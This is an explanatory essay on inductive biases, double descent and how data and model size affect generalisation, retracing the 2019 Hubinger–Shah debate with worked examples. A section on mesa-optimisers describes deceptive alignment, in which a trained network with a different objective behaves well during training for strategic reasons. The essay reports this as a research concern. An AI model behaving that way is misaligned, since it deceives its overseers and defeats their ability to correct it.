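# Inductive biases at scale: the separate effects of dataset size and model size on generalisation

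## What inductive biases are and what it means for them to matter

A machine learning procedure takes a set of examples and returns a function, which is a rule that gives an output for every possible input, including inputs absent from the examples. Many functions usually agree with the same examples, so something besides the examples must determine which one the procedure returns. Researchers call this *inductive bias*. Neural networks, which compute their outputs by passing numbers through layers of adjustable weights, have several kinds of inductive bias, and researchers disagree about whether these biases matter more or less as networks and their datasets grow.

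The straight line y = x passes through the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). So does the curve y = x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2) for any number c, because the added product is zero at x = 0, 1 and 2. All of these functions fit the three points exactly, so we can't choose between them from the points alone, yet their predictions differ elsewhere. At x = 4, the line gives 4, the curve with c = 1 gives 28, and the curve with c = −1 gives −20.

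A penalty on large coefficients is one way to choose among the curves. An even penalty selects the curve whose squared coefficients have the smallest sum when it is written out in powers of x. This is the curve with c = −1/7, not the straight line, and it gives about 0.57 at x = 4. A steep penalty, which multiplies the weight on a squared coefficient by ten for each additional power of x, selects a curve much nearer the line, giving 3.75 at the same point. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, also uses a penalty that rises with the power of x to show that a very flexible polynomial can still produce a nearly straight line when the data lie on one. Both curves selected here fit the data perfectly, so the difference between their values at x = 4 comes entirely from the penalty.

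The same thing happens when the outputs are categories. *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and DesJardins, 1995) gives the example of a learner that sees two blocks on a table, a small blue cube that stays put and a small red sphere that rolls off. The rules "blue blocks are stable" and "cubes are stable" both fit these examples, but they predict different outcomes for a small blue sphere. Colour here is a *shortcut*, a simple feature that predicts the training labels but fails in other conditions.

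An inductive bias is anything other than the training data that makes a learning procedure tend to return one function rather than another. Some writers use the term more narrowly. In part of their argument in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) use it only for whatever selects among functions that fit the data perfectly, and not for methods that give up some fit for simplicity. The broader definition covers both.

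### Where the biases come from

*Architecture bias* comes from the design of the network, regardless of the method used to train it. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so it handles a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears. Wilson distinguishes hard biases, which rule functions out, from soft ones, which only make them less favoured. For example, a degree-2 polynomial cannot bend like a cubic, while a degree-15 polynomial with heavier penalties on higher-order terms can if the better fit outweighs the penalty. Wilson fitted both of these and an unpenalised degree-15 polynomial to three target functions at a range of dataset sizes. The penalised polynomial did as well as the others or better throughout.

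*Optimiser bias* comes from the method used to search for weights. This is usually gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces error on the training data. In linear regression with more parameters than data points, gradient descent started from zero converges to the *minimum-norm solution*, which has the smallest sum of squared parameters of all the solutions that fit the data exactly. In the three-point example, this is the curve with c = −1/7, which gradient descent would find without an explicit penalty.

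The two kinds of bias also combine. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) points out that gradient descent favours features with larger numerical values, since these need smaller coefficients. Shrinking the higher powers of x before training would therefore turn the even penalty into the steep one, with the optimiser unchanged. The optimiser's settings also matter: according to *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026), a higher learning rate (a larger step at each update) can steer training away from solutions where a small change in the weights changes the error sharply.

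*Regularisation* deliberately adds something to training to discourage some functions. Weight decay, for example, penalises large weights. *Initialisation*, the choice of starting weights, has subtler effects. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites evidence that the size of the starting weights can influence whether a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, learns a general rule or memorises its examples. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) study a network simple enough to solve on paper, in which each input's coefficient is built from products of weights in two layers. Large starting weights lead this network to the minimum-norm solution, while small ones lead it to the solution whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values, which relies on only a few inputs.

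Earlier training is also a source of bias. Developers commonly pretrain a network on a large general dataset and then fine-tune it on a smaller one. During fine-tuning, the effect of the pretraining data acts as a bias, because it helps determine which of the functions that fit the new examples the network learns. Anguita and colleagues found that, in their model, the ratio of starting weights between the two layers doesn't affect the function learned in pretraining but does change what the network learns in fine-tuning.

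### Data, parameters and the interpolation threshold

*Dataset size* (D) is the number of training examples or, for a language model, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words). *Model size* (N) is the number of adjustable parameters. *Training error* is the error on the training examples, and *test error* is the error on new examples from the same source. A function *generalises* when its test error is low.

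*Interpolation* means fitting every training example exactly, including those with wrong labels. Wrong labels, accidental or deliberate, are called *label noise*. Large networks interpolate easily. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss a 2017 experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and co-workers replaced the labels of an image dataset with random ones. Standard networks still fitted the training set almost perfectly, although there was no pattern to learn and test error was necessarily high. The same networks generalised well when trained on the true labels. These networks can therefore represent, and training can reach, functions that fit the training set but are useless on other data. Low training error alone is not evidence that training has avoided such functions.

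The *interpolation threshold* is the point at which a model can just fit every training example. A model is *overparameterised* if it is past this point and *underparameterised* if it falls short. We can find the threshold for polynomials by counting coefficients. A cubic has four, so it can pass through any four points with different inputs. Counting parameters is not a reliable way to find the threshold for neural networks. OpenAI reports from its researchers' experiments that the threshold changes with the optimisation algorithm, the number of examples and the amount of label noise.

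*Double descent* is a pattern in test error as model size grows with the dataset fixed. Test error first falls, because a larger model can capture more of the real pattern. It then rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold and falls again beyond it, sometimes below its earlier minimum. OpenAI's researchers offer an intuition for this, but not a proof. At the threshold, effectively only one function fits the training data, and forcing it through even slightly wrong labels badly distorts it elsewhere. For example, if the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) are recorded with the second as (1, 2), the only cubic through them gives 8 at x = 4 instead of 4. Past the threshold, many functions fit, some of them good, and the optimiser's bias determines which one is chosen. Regularisation or stopping training early can remove the peak.

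### Priors and posteriors

Much of the argument about scale uses terms from Bayesian statistics. The *prior* is the weight a reasoner gives each hypothesis before seeing the data, and the *posterior* is the weight afterwards. The reasoner computes the posterior by multiplying each hypothesis's prior weight by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescaling the weights so that they sum to one.

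Suppose hypothesis A starts with a hundred times the weight of hypothesis B, but each new observation is twice as probable under B. After seven observations, B is ahead, 128 to 100. After twenty, it leads by more than ten thousand to one, and the starting weights hardly matter, which statisticians describe by saying that the prior has washed out. But however much data arrives, a hypothesis with a prior weight of zero stays at zero, and two hypotheses that assign the same probability to everything observed keep the same ratio of weights. The line and the cubics through the same three points are an example of the second case.

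Lavie and colleagues describe an inductive bias in Bayesian terms, as a choice of prior over functions. A neural network trained in the ordinary way has no explicit prior, but the analogy is useful as long as one remembers that training need not follow Bayes's rule.

### Sensitivity, benefit and strength of preference

An inductive bias can have "influence" in three senses. *Sensitivity* is how much replacing the bias with another changes predictions when dataset size D and model size N are fixed. *Benefit* is how much the bias lowers test error. *Strength of preference* is how strongly the training procedure favours some functions over others before it has seen any data.

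*Quantifying Observed Prior Impact* (Jones, Trangucci and Chen, 2020) distinguishes the amount of information in a prior from the prior's effect on the estimate. In the simplest case, someone estimates an average from n measurements, starting from a guess that counts for as much as r measurements. The guess then has a weight of r/(n + r) in the final estimate. With r = 10, that weight is one half after 10 measurements and one per cent after 990. The preference for the guess is equally strong in both cases, but the estimate is much less sensitive to it after 990 measurements. The paper adds that the shift in the estimate also depends on how far the guess is from the data, so a wild enough guess can still move the estimate a long way.

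Benefit can fall while strength and sensitivity rise. Suppose we have ten measurements, each with a variance of 1, and a guess that is off by 0.5. Without the guess, the expected squared error is 0.100. If the guess counts as one measurement, it has a weight of 9 per cent and the error falls to 0.085. If it counts as thirty, it has a weight of 75 per cent and the error rises to 0.147, which is worse than using no guess.

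Lavie and colleagues give an example closer to machine learning. They fitted polynomials to three target functions and rescaled the features to vary how strongly the set-up favoured low powers. Below the interpolation threshold, this made no difference, because only one solution minimises the training error and rescaling does not alter it. Above the threshold, it could lower or raise test error, although a wide range of settings worked well.

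Whether a bias helps therefore depends on the task. Many researchers expect a preference for simple functions to help generally, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem linking the simplicity of an individual function to low error on new data. They also note that what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe the function. So the benefit of a bias has to be measured case by case. It also has to be measured against a stated alternative bias, because a procedure with no inductive bias could not choose a function.

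### Three ways of scaling

"Scaling up", like "influence", is ambiguous. It can mean adding data at fixed model size, adding parameters at fixed dataset size, or increasing both. The opening example is small enough to try all three. The table gives the predictions at x = 4 under the even and the steep penalty, for cubics (four coefficients) and quartics (five), fitted to either the original three points or those three plus (3, 3).

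| Points (D) | Coefficients (N) | Even penalty | Steep penalty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.57 | 3.75 | 3.18 |
| 3 | 5 | −16.87 | 3.34 | 20.21 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 4.74 | 4.02 | 0.72 |

The last column gives the sensitivity. Adding a point lowers it for both cubics and quartics, while adding a coefficient raises it for either set of points. Adding one point and one coefficient to the first row lowers it from 3.18 to 0.72. The penalties follow the same rules throughout, so none of these differences comes from a change in how steeply either penalty favours low powers. Sensitivity is also separate from benefit, which depends on the true curve. If the true value at x = 4 is 4, the steep penalty is the better choice wherever the two differ, but if the true curve fell to −17 there, the three-point quartic would do far better with the even penalty.

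*Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (2023) treats data and inductive bias as substitutes, so a learner with fewer examples needs more bias to reach the same test error. *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (Boopathy, Yue and colleagues, 2024) measures the required bias in bits. If one in 1,024 of the functions that fit the training data also generalises well, picking out a good one takes ten bits of bias. A larger model adds functions that fit the data, which can raise or lower the share that generalises well. The required bias goes up if that share shrinks and down if it grows, so it can't be determined from the parameter count alone.

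Laboratories mostly increase data and parameters together, though not in a constant ratio. The 2022 Chinchilla study found, as summarised in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that the best use of a given computing budget is to keep model size and training tokens growing in roughly equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers often use far more tokens than that, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Llama 3 8B, for example, had roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, training data per active parameter (one the model uses for a given token) grew 3.1 times a year from 2022 to August 2025 among models whose weights anyone can download. By August 2025, recent models had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. Data for these models have grown faster than parameters, so scaling has looked more like adding data at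 fixed size than the phrase "ever larger models" suggests.

Two claims about scale are in dispute. The first is that the influence of inductive biases becomes negligible as datasets and models both grow. Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub, reported and rejected this view in *Inductive biases stick around* (2019). The second, which Rohin Shah put forward in a comment on that post, is that their influence falls as data grow at fixed model size and rises as models grow at fixed dataset size.

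## The 2019 exchange between Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah

The disagreement between AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah began with OpenAI's double descent experiments, published in December 2019. Hubinger explained the results the day they came out, in *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”*. Shah then asked him at a conference why he thought double descent was so important, and Hubinger answered on 18 December with *Inductive biases stick around*. Shah replied in the comments and in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research.

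### Hubinger's argument

In the first post, Hubinger starts from a hypothesis of Mikhail Belkin and co-workers, who had described double descent earlier. Every model past the interpolation threshold fits the training data perfectly, so differences in fit can't explain why the larger ones do better on new data. A larger model can represent more functions that fit, and these may include a simpler function. Hubinger applies this to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, which uses a small random batch of examples at each step. SGD's inductive biases can determine which function is learned only past the threshold, where many functions fit the data.

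In the second post, evhub used this explanation to argue against the view that inductive biases become negligible as datasets and models both grow. He had sometimes heard people infer this from the fact that Bayesian priors wash out, and he thought it was quite wrong. Once a model has zero training error, it can't improve by fitting the training data better, so any further gain from size must come from its "implicit prior", the preferences that the architecture and SGD impose even without explicit regularisation. He argued that if most modern machine learning happens past the threshold, the most successful techniques will be those that find the simplest model that fits the data.

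Hubinger then concluded that larger models can be simpler than smaller ones, which he admitted sounds "somewhat crazy". Among models with zero training error, the larger ones generalise better. Since they all fit the training data equally well, he attributed the difference to the larger models being a better match for SGD's inductive biases. If those biases roughly favour simplicity, the larger models are simpler.

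Simplicity here has to mean something other than having few parameters, and Hubinger considered Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Larger networks have a lot of noise in their weights, so he did not think their Kolmogorov complexity is lower, but he suspected that it would be if one could count only the "essential complexity".

The polynomials fitted to (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) test this reasoning. With three coefficients, only the line y = x fits, and its squared coefficients sum to 1. With four coefficients, the even penalty selects a curve with a sum of 0.71, and with five, the sum is 0.51. The sum can't rise, because the larger model can still represent every curve that the smaller one could. So the larger model is simpler by the penalty's measure, whatever the true function is. But the prediction at x = 4 goes from 4 to 0.57 to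 −16.87, and if the true function is the line, each "simpler" curve is worse than the last. Satisfying the bias better improves generalisation only when the bias suits the task. Hubinger infers greater simplicity from better generalisation, which requires the same assumption.

Hubinger limited his conclusion to models with zero training error. He wrote that larger models can certainly have more essential complexity when training error is above zero. He also thought that biases matter a lot when training is short, because the model has not learned much from the data. This left the interpolation threshold as the only region where biases matter little.

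The commenter Matthew Barnett asked whether a person's concept of a dog should then be simpler than an image classifier's. Hubinger answered that double descent definitely supports the claim only for models trained on the same dataset. A brain has learned from far more data than the classifier, so its concept is probably more complicated.

### Shah's reply: data and parameters separately

Shah wrote that the claim Hubinger was attacking confused him. He understood the Bayesian result to imply that inductive biases matter less as the dataset grows *at fixed model size*. This agrees with double descent, because enough data makes any model underparameterised, and in that regime more data improves performance as usual. At fixed dataset size, he expected inductive biases to matter more as parameters are added, because picking out the right model takes more information while the data provide the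 same amount. This agrees with what happens in the overparameterised regime.

Shah suggested a geometric picture of the rule in the newsletter. Each training example defines a direction in parameter space along which training error increases. If there are more parameters than examples, some directions remain free, and a bias can move the model along them without worsening the fit. A linear model with 1,500 parameters and 1,000 independent examples has 500 free directions. Adding 500 examples would remove them all, while adding 500 parameters would double them. Ten times as many of both leaves 5,000 free directions, still a third of the total, but ten times the examples with five times the parameters leaves none. So when data and parameters grow together, the outcome depends on their ratio.

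With a fixed dataset, Hubinger and Shah both expect biases to have more influence as parameters are added past the threshold. Shah's reason is slightly too simple, though, because by Boopathy and colleagues' measure a larger model can need either more or less information.

Shah and Hubinger disagree about what happens when data keep growing after the model has become underparameterised. Under Shah's rule, the influence of biases keeps falling. Hubinger says it is lowest at the threshold, with biases "quite relevant" on both sides. Shah is right about optimiser bias in linear regression, because every optimiser that reaches the single minimum returns the same function. Hubinger bases the opposite view on short training, which concerns training time rather than the amount of data. Architecture bias, however, can persist as data grow. A model that can represent only straight lines will keep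 returning straight lines however many points on a curve it is trained on, because it gives every other function a prior weight of zero.

Shah's rule implies that more data reduces the influence of inductive biases, but this doesn't always improve predictions. In one of the OpenAI experiments that Hubinger describes, training on four and a half times as much data *increased* test error. Hubinger's explanation is that the extra data moved the threshold, so a network that had been comfortably past it no longer was.

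### Likelihood descent and prior descent

Hubinger suspected that even a Bayesian learner could show double descent. In his model, the set of available hypotheses keeps growing during training, and at each step the learner selects the one with the highest posterior probability. With noisy data, he expected a "likelihood descent" first, as hypotheses that fit better become available, followed by overfitting near the threshold. Past the threshold the fit can't improve, so the learner moves to hypotheses with higher prior probability, a "prior descent".

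The table gives an invented example in which the true function is a smooth curve and the measurements are noisy. The values are in bits. Each additional bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so the learner chooses the hypothesis with the lowest total.

| Hypothesis, in order of arrival | Prior cost | Cost of misfit | Total | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 5 | 60 | 65 | High |
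| True curve | 10 | 40 | 50 | Low |
| Contorted curve through every point | 45 | 0 | 45 | High |
| True curve with a small kink at each point | 30 | 0 | 30 | Low |

The learner switches to each hypothesis as it becomes available, so test error falls, rises and falls again. The last hypothesis fits the data as well as the one before it, but has a higher prior probability.

Shah pointed out that double descent occurs in this set-up because the best hypothesis was missing earlier, and Bayesian methods tend to do badly when that happens. Hubinger agreed that this was exactly his model. Shah also objected to the name "likelihood descent", since a Bayesian learner uses the prior from the start and might therefore never choose a hypothesis that memorises the data. If the contorted curve were listed at 55 bits in the table, the learner would keep the true curve until the kinked one became available,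 and there would be no peak.

Shah also saw a route to double descent that doesn't require the truth to be missing. The learner could pass over the truth for a hypothesis that memorises the data, and later settle on an almost-right one that predicts the noise by luck, as in the last three rows of the table. He guessed that one could engineer such a case but that it wouldn't arise naturally in synthetic examples. Judging by the numbers, this may be because writing the noise into a hypothesis should normally add about as many bits of prior as it removes from the fit, which would bring the total back to about 50. In both of the last two rows, it adds fewer bits than it removes.

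Hubinger accepted the point about the prior for a truly Bayesian learner, but thought it plausible that current machine learning gives SGD's implicit prior too little weight compared with fitting the data. Shah replied that a prior with no effect until after interpolation would explain double descent, but that such a prior "itself needs explaining".

### Whether biases only break ties

OpenAI's researchers had offered much the same intuition as Hubinger, and Shah's objection in the Alignment Newsletter applies to both. He argued that whatever selects the better model acts throughout training, so it should already have pushed a network at the threshold towards a function that generalises. A penalty on large weights, for example, applies at every step and to networks of every size.

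In the comments on the first post, Hubinger answered that training is almost entirely about reducing the loss (a measure of error), and in effect uses inductive bias only to choose between functions with equal loss. At the threshold, there are few such functions to choose between. He added that training can reach more functions as it goes on, which would explain why test error can also rise and fall during the training of a single network.

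Shah said he would accept the explanation if biases were tiebreakers, but he objected that the loss usually includes the penalty on weights from the start. He allowed that the relevant bias might come from something else, since some of the experiments used no regularisation. In that case, he wanted to know what in the training dynamics makes that bias a tiebreaker.

In linear regression, gradient descent started from zero never moves the parameters in directions the training examples leave free, so the bias acts throughout training, as Shah says. At the threshold there are no free directions, so the bias makes no difference to the result if training runs to convergence, as Hubinger says. An explicit penalty, by contrast, competes with the fit and changes the result even at the threshold. Neither case explains the rise and fall during training. Shah acknowledged that his geometric picture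 doesn't explain it well, and Hubinger proposed that the set of reachable functions grows, but did not measure it.

Shah also doubted that double descent was common enough to support Hubinger's conclusion. Hubinger had inferred from double descent that larger models are simpler. Shah believed that larger models are more complex, so he inferred that "something crazy" was happening with double descent. He objected that Belkin's group had switched from single decision trees to collections of trees at the threshold, when combining trees was already known to reduce error. He also objected that their neural networks below the threshold started from the weights of the previous, smaller network, while those above it started afresh. When every network started afresh, accuracy at the threshold rose from about 80 to 85 per cent and the peak became so small that Shah thought it could be noise. The OpenAI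 experiments convinced him that the effect was real, but in most of them it appeared only when 10 to 20 per cent of the labels were wrong.

A commenter called samsamoa objected that the peak appears only if one trains far longer than necessary, and said that performance always improves with more data and bigger models under early stopping, which ends training when error on a separate set of examples stops falling. Hubinger replied that this made sense, but that double descent still helps explain *why* bigger models are better, namely that they have better inductive biases as well as room for more data. samsamoa disputed only the idea of a sharp change from one source of improvement to the other.

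Early stopping is a bigger problem for Hubinger's account than his reply suggests. It is an inductive bias under the broad definition, so if it removes the peak, a bias has a large benefit at the threshold, where Hubinger said biases matter least. His claim holds only for biases that choose among functions that fit the training data perfectly, because biases that give up some of that fit can matter a great deal at the threshold.

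### Mesa-optimisers and the meaning of "simple"

Hubinger cared about this because of *mesa-optimisers*. He co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which introduced the term. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possibilities for ones that score well on an explicit objective. A mesa-optimiser is a trained network that is itself an optimiser. For example, a chess network might search by comparing possible moves. The danger is that the network's objective may differ from the one its developers trained it for.

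Hubinger regards mesa-optimisers as simple, compressed policies, since one search procedure can replace many separate rules. This is a reason to expect large networks to become mesa-optimisers if they do better partly by being simpler, but a weak one if simplicity stops mattering as networks grow. In the first post he adds that a preference for simple and fast functions could favour networks that pursue a simpler proxy for the intended objective. It might even favour *deceptive alignment*, in which a network with some other objective behaves well during training for strategic reasons.

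In the comments, John_Maxwell argued that this reasoning confuses two meanings of "simple". A function can be smooth, so that small changes in input produce only small changes in output, or it can have a short description. A tall square wave has a short description but isn't smooth, while a random walk, in Maxwell's example, is smooth but needs a long description. Penalising squared weights makes a network smoother without shortening its description, and storing the weights at lower precision shortens the description without making the network smoother. The case for mesa-optimisers seems to rely on short descriptions, but SGD may be biased towards smooth functions. Maxwell added that even if smooth functions also tend to be compressible, it doesn't follow that the ones SGD finds include mesa-optimisers.

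Hubinger did not answer this in the thread, and it is a serious gap in the argument. Double descent can show at most that larger networks do better on whatever property SGD is biased towards, which may not be the kind of simplicity that a search procedure has.

According to a later comment on evhub's post, the gap is even wider. A search procedure is short when written as a program because it repeats the same steps in a loop. A basic network uses each weight once per pass, so it has to learn each repetition separately in different weights. Transformers reuse their weights across all the words of a text, but in parallel, so one step can't build on the result of the previous one. This limit applies only within a single pass, because a language model that reads back its own output can carry out steps in sequence.

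Shah thought the case for mesa-optimisation shouldn't depend on double descent. In the following week's Alignment Newsletter, he predicted that powerful AI systems would be "severely underparameterized" because there is so much data to learn from. In that case, the claim that larger models are simpler would not apply to them. He argued that humans are also underparameterised but should still count as mesa-optimisers.

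A reader asked why he believed this. Shah replied that even the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, did not fit its training data perfectly. He added that people come nowhere near recalling everything they have seen and heard, and that evolution, which he took as the model for many plans to build general AI, used vastly more data than one lifetime provides. The reader objected that an overparameterised system need only be *able* to fit its data, and that the brain has about 30,000 synapses for every second of life. Shah answered that the effect Hubinger described appears only after training to zero loss. He granted the point about synapses but said the brain also has much else to do, such as controlling movement.

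This exchange narrowed the disagreement considerably. A further reply, apparently from Hubinger, broadly agreed that artificial general intelligence would be quite underparameterised. It maintained only that double descent shows something important, that larger models can do better by being simpler and not just by fitting more data. But Hubinger's evidence comes from models with zero training error, and he had said that larger models can be more complex before that point. Double descent therefore doesn't settle whether the lesson carries over to underparameterised systems. Whether language models are underparameterised is also an empirical question.

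### Shah's later view

Shah later came to favour a different explanation of double descent, from *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) by Zitong Yang and colleagues. The paper uses "bias" in its statistical sense, which is different from inductive bias. If the same network is trained on many datasets drawn from the same source, bias is how far the average of its predictions is from the truth, and variance is how much the individual predictions differ from that average. Yang and colleagues found that bias falls steadily as networks get wider, while variance rises and then falls. If bias is large at first and variance later overtakes it, the total error falls, rises and falls again. Wrong labels add variance, which would explain why most experiments needed them to produce a clear peak.

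In a later Alignment Newsletter, Shah speculated about why variance rises and then falls. He suggested that real datasets contain a few patterns that every model learns, plus many small ones that a model may or may not learn. If there are ten small patterns, a network with room for one could learn any of the ten, a network with room for five could learn any of 252 combinations, and a network with room for nine could learn any of only ten combinations. Medium-sized networks would then differ most from each other. Shah found this explanation too high-level because it relies on an unclear notion of what counts as a pattern.

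In a comment on Hubinger's first post, Shah wrote that he now believed double descent was real and that bias and variance explained it. He guessed that the arguments in Hubinger's two posts would not hold up, though he had not thought about it much. The new explanation removes one reason for believing that larger networks are simpler, since it accounts for the shape of the error curve without relying on simplicity. This explanation is easier to reconcile with Shah's own rule for a fixed dataset, because when variance falls, predictions depend less on which examples were in the training set, as one would expect if the training procedure's inductive biases were determining more of the result.

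## Linear regression with more parameters than data points

In linear regression, we can calculate exactly how much of an inductive bias remains after training. The model multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results, so its size N is the number of features. We train the weights to minimise the squared error on D examples. The starting point of gradient descent is the easiest bias to change, because changing it doesn't affect the data, the available functions or the update rule.

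### How much of the starting point survives

Suppose the true weights are (3, 1) and the only training example has features (1, 2), which makes its label 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit it. Each update of gradient descent adds a multiple of (1, 2) to the weights. Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the weights move to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), and the error halves with each update as they converge to (1, 2). Starting from (4, 0), they converge to (4.2, 0.4). Both solutions fit the training example, but for the input (1, 0), where the true value is 3, the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 4.2.

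The two solutions differ only along the direction (2, −1), which is perpendicular to the example. Moving the weights in this direction doesn't change the fit, so gradient descent never moves them that way. With a second example in a new direction, such as (1, 1) with label 4, only the weights (3, 1) fit both examples, and gradient descent reaches them from any starting point. Adding (2, 4) with label 10 instead would not rule out any solutions, because it is the first example doubled.

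For any number of examples, let X be the matrix with one example per row and y the list of labels. Gradient descent from w₀ ends at

X⁺y + (I − X⁺X)w₀

Here X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X, the matrix that turns the labels into the minimum-norm solution, and I is the identity matrix. The second term is the part of w₀ that is perpendicular to every training input. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof for w₀ = 0. Every update is a combination of the training inputs, so the weights are too, and the minimum-norm solution is the only best fit of that form. Measuring the weights from w₀ instead of from zero gives the general formula.

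To see how the second term depends on scale, suppose the features are independent normal variables with variance 1, so that no direction is special (the data are isotropic). When D is below N, the examples span a randomly oriented D-dimensional subspace of the N-dimensional space of weights. On average, this subspace contains a fraction D/N of the squared length of any fixed vector. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) also uses this fact. The share of the starting weights' squared length that survives training is therefore 1 − D/N on average past the interpolation threshold and zero before it.

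If we train from two different sets of initial weights, the same share of the squared difference between them remains after training. With isotropic inputs, this remaining difference equals the expected squared difference between the two models' predictions, so the formula directly measures how sensitive the predictions are to the initial weights.

| Examples (D) | N = 100 | N = 500 | N = 1,000 | N = 2,000 | N = 10,000 |
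|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 500 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 90% |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

This formula expresses Shah's rule, since the share falls down each column and rises along each row. Hubinger attacked the view that biases become negligible as datasets and models both grow. That view is false here unless data grow fast enough to catch up with the parameters, because the share depends only on the ratio of data to parameters.

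Hubinger's account, in which biases matter least at the threshold where parameters and data points are equal in number and more on both sides, fits only the half of the table where parameters outnumber data points. With fewer parameters than data points, the starting weights have no influence on the result, however much data we add. He expected otherwise because training is short, which we can also check for large models with half as many examples as parameters, equally many, and twice as many. After 100 updates at the largest step size that Hastie and colleagues' proof allows, the shares of the starting weights' influence that survive are about 50 per cent, 8 per cent and less than 0.01 per cent. Short training does leave some influence at the threshold, because the data constrain some directions so weakly that the weights move along them very slowly. But the share still falls steadily as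 data are added, and it doesn't rise again once examples outnumber parameters.

### What the bias does to the error

Hastie and colleagues calculate the test error of the minimum-norm solution when D and N are both large. Write g for N/D, r² for the sum of the squared true weights (the signal) and σ² for the variance of the noise in the labels. Leaving out the noise in the new labels themselves, which no model can predict, the expected squared error is

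- σ²g/(1 − g) short of the threshold, where g is below 1;
- r²(1 − 1/g) + σ²/(g − 1) past it.

The factor 1 − 1/g is again the surviving share. The first part of the error arises because the weights in the free directions stay at their starting value of zero, while the true weights are not zero. The second part comes from fitting the noise. The table gives both parts for a signal of 5 and a noise variance of 1. A model that always predicts zero has an error of 5.

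| N/D | Surviving share | Error from the start | Error from noise | Total error | Sum of squared fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 14.00 |
| 1.1 | 9% | 0.45 | 10.00 | 10.45 | 14.55 |
| 1.8 | 44% | 2.22 | 1.25 | 3.47 | 4.03 |
| 3 | 67% | 3.33 | 0.50 | 3.83 | 2.17 |
| 10 | 90% | 4.50 | 0.11 | 4.61 | 0.61 |

Past the threshold, the error is lowest near N/D = 1.8 and then climbs. From there to N/D = 10, the sensitivity to the start doubles, and the model's advantage over always predicting zero shrinks from about 1.5 to 0.4. The sum of squares, in the last column, is relevant to Hubinger's claim that larger models are simpler. It keeps falling past the threshold even after the predictions have begun to get worse, as it did for the polynomials fitted to three points.

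Whether starting at zero is a good bias depends on the alternative. For a different start w₀, we replace r² in the formula with the squared distance from w₀ to the true weights. In the two-weight example, the squared distance is 10 from (0, 0) and 2 from (4, 0), so (4, 0) is the better start. Its advantage is the surviving share times the difference between the two squared distances. Adding parameters raises the surviving share, so it increases the advantage of the better start.

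Starting from random weights usually increases the error. If each initial weight has variance s² and is unrelated to the true weights, this adds (N − D)s² to the expected error past the threshold. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani and Saxe, 2017) calls the directions that gradient descent does not change a "frozen subspace", and concludes that low error in this regime requires small initial weights. *Minnorm training* (2018) describes an algorithm that shrinks the weights in those directions during training. In its experiments on deep linear networks, which stack several layers but still compute a linear function, the algorithm's test error did not depend on the size of the initial weights, while the error under ordinary gradient descent grew with that size.

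### Adding data near the threshold

Nakkiran keeps the model at 1,000 parameters and varies the number of examples instead. The signal is 1 and the noise is small, with a variance of 0.01. By his formula, the error is 0.51 with 500 examples and 0.19 with 900. It rises to 1.00 with 990 examples and grows without limit as the number of examples approaches 1,000. It falls to 0.10 with 1,100 examples and 0.01 with 2,000. The averages of 50 simulated runs followed this curve closely.

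Increasing the number of examples from 900 to 990 reduces the share of the initial weights that remains after training from 10 per cent to 1 per cent and makes the error five times as large.

The error rises because most of a late input lies in the space that earlier inputs already span. To fit the new label while still fitting the old ones, the weights can move only along the small part of the input outside that space, and the shorter that part is, the further they have to move. In the two-weight example, if a second input (1.1, 2) is added and its label is recorded as 5.5 instead of the true 5.3, the only weights that fit both labels are (5, 0), far from the true weights (3, 1). If the second input is instead (2, −1), perpendicular to the first, the same error of 0.2 in its label gives (3.08, 0.96).

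For an input with 1,000 features, the remainder's average squared length is 500 after 500 examples but only 1 after 999. Past 1,000 examples, the model no longer has to fit every label exactly, and the noise begins to average out.

This also qualifies Hubinger's explanation of the peak, which was that only one solution fits the training data at the threshold, so inductive biases cannot affect which one is chosen. That is correct, but the starting point also has no influence with 2,000 examples, where the error is tiny. The starting point's lack of influence increases the error only when the data also determine the weights poorly.

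### When the largest models do best

In the calculations so far, the best model is underparameterised because of how the problem is set up. The features are independent, the true function uses all N of them, and the signal stays at 5 whatever N is. Increasing N therefore spreads the same signal over more features, which changes the task rather than just making the model larger.

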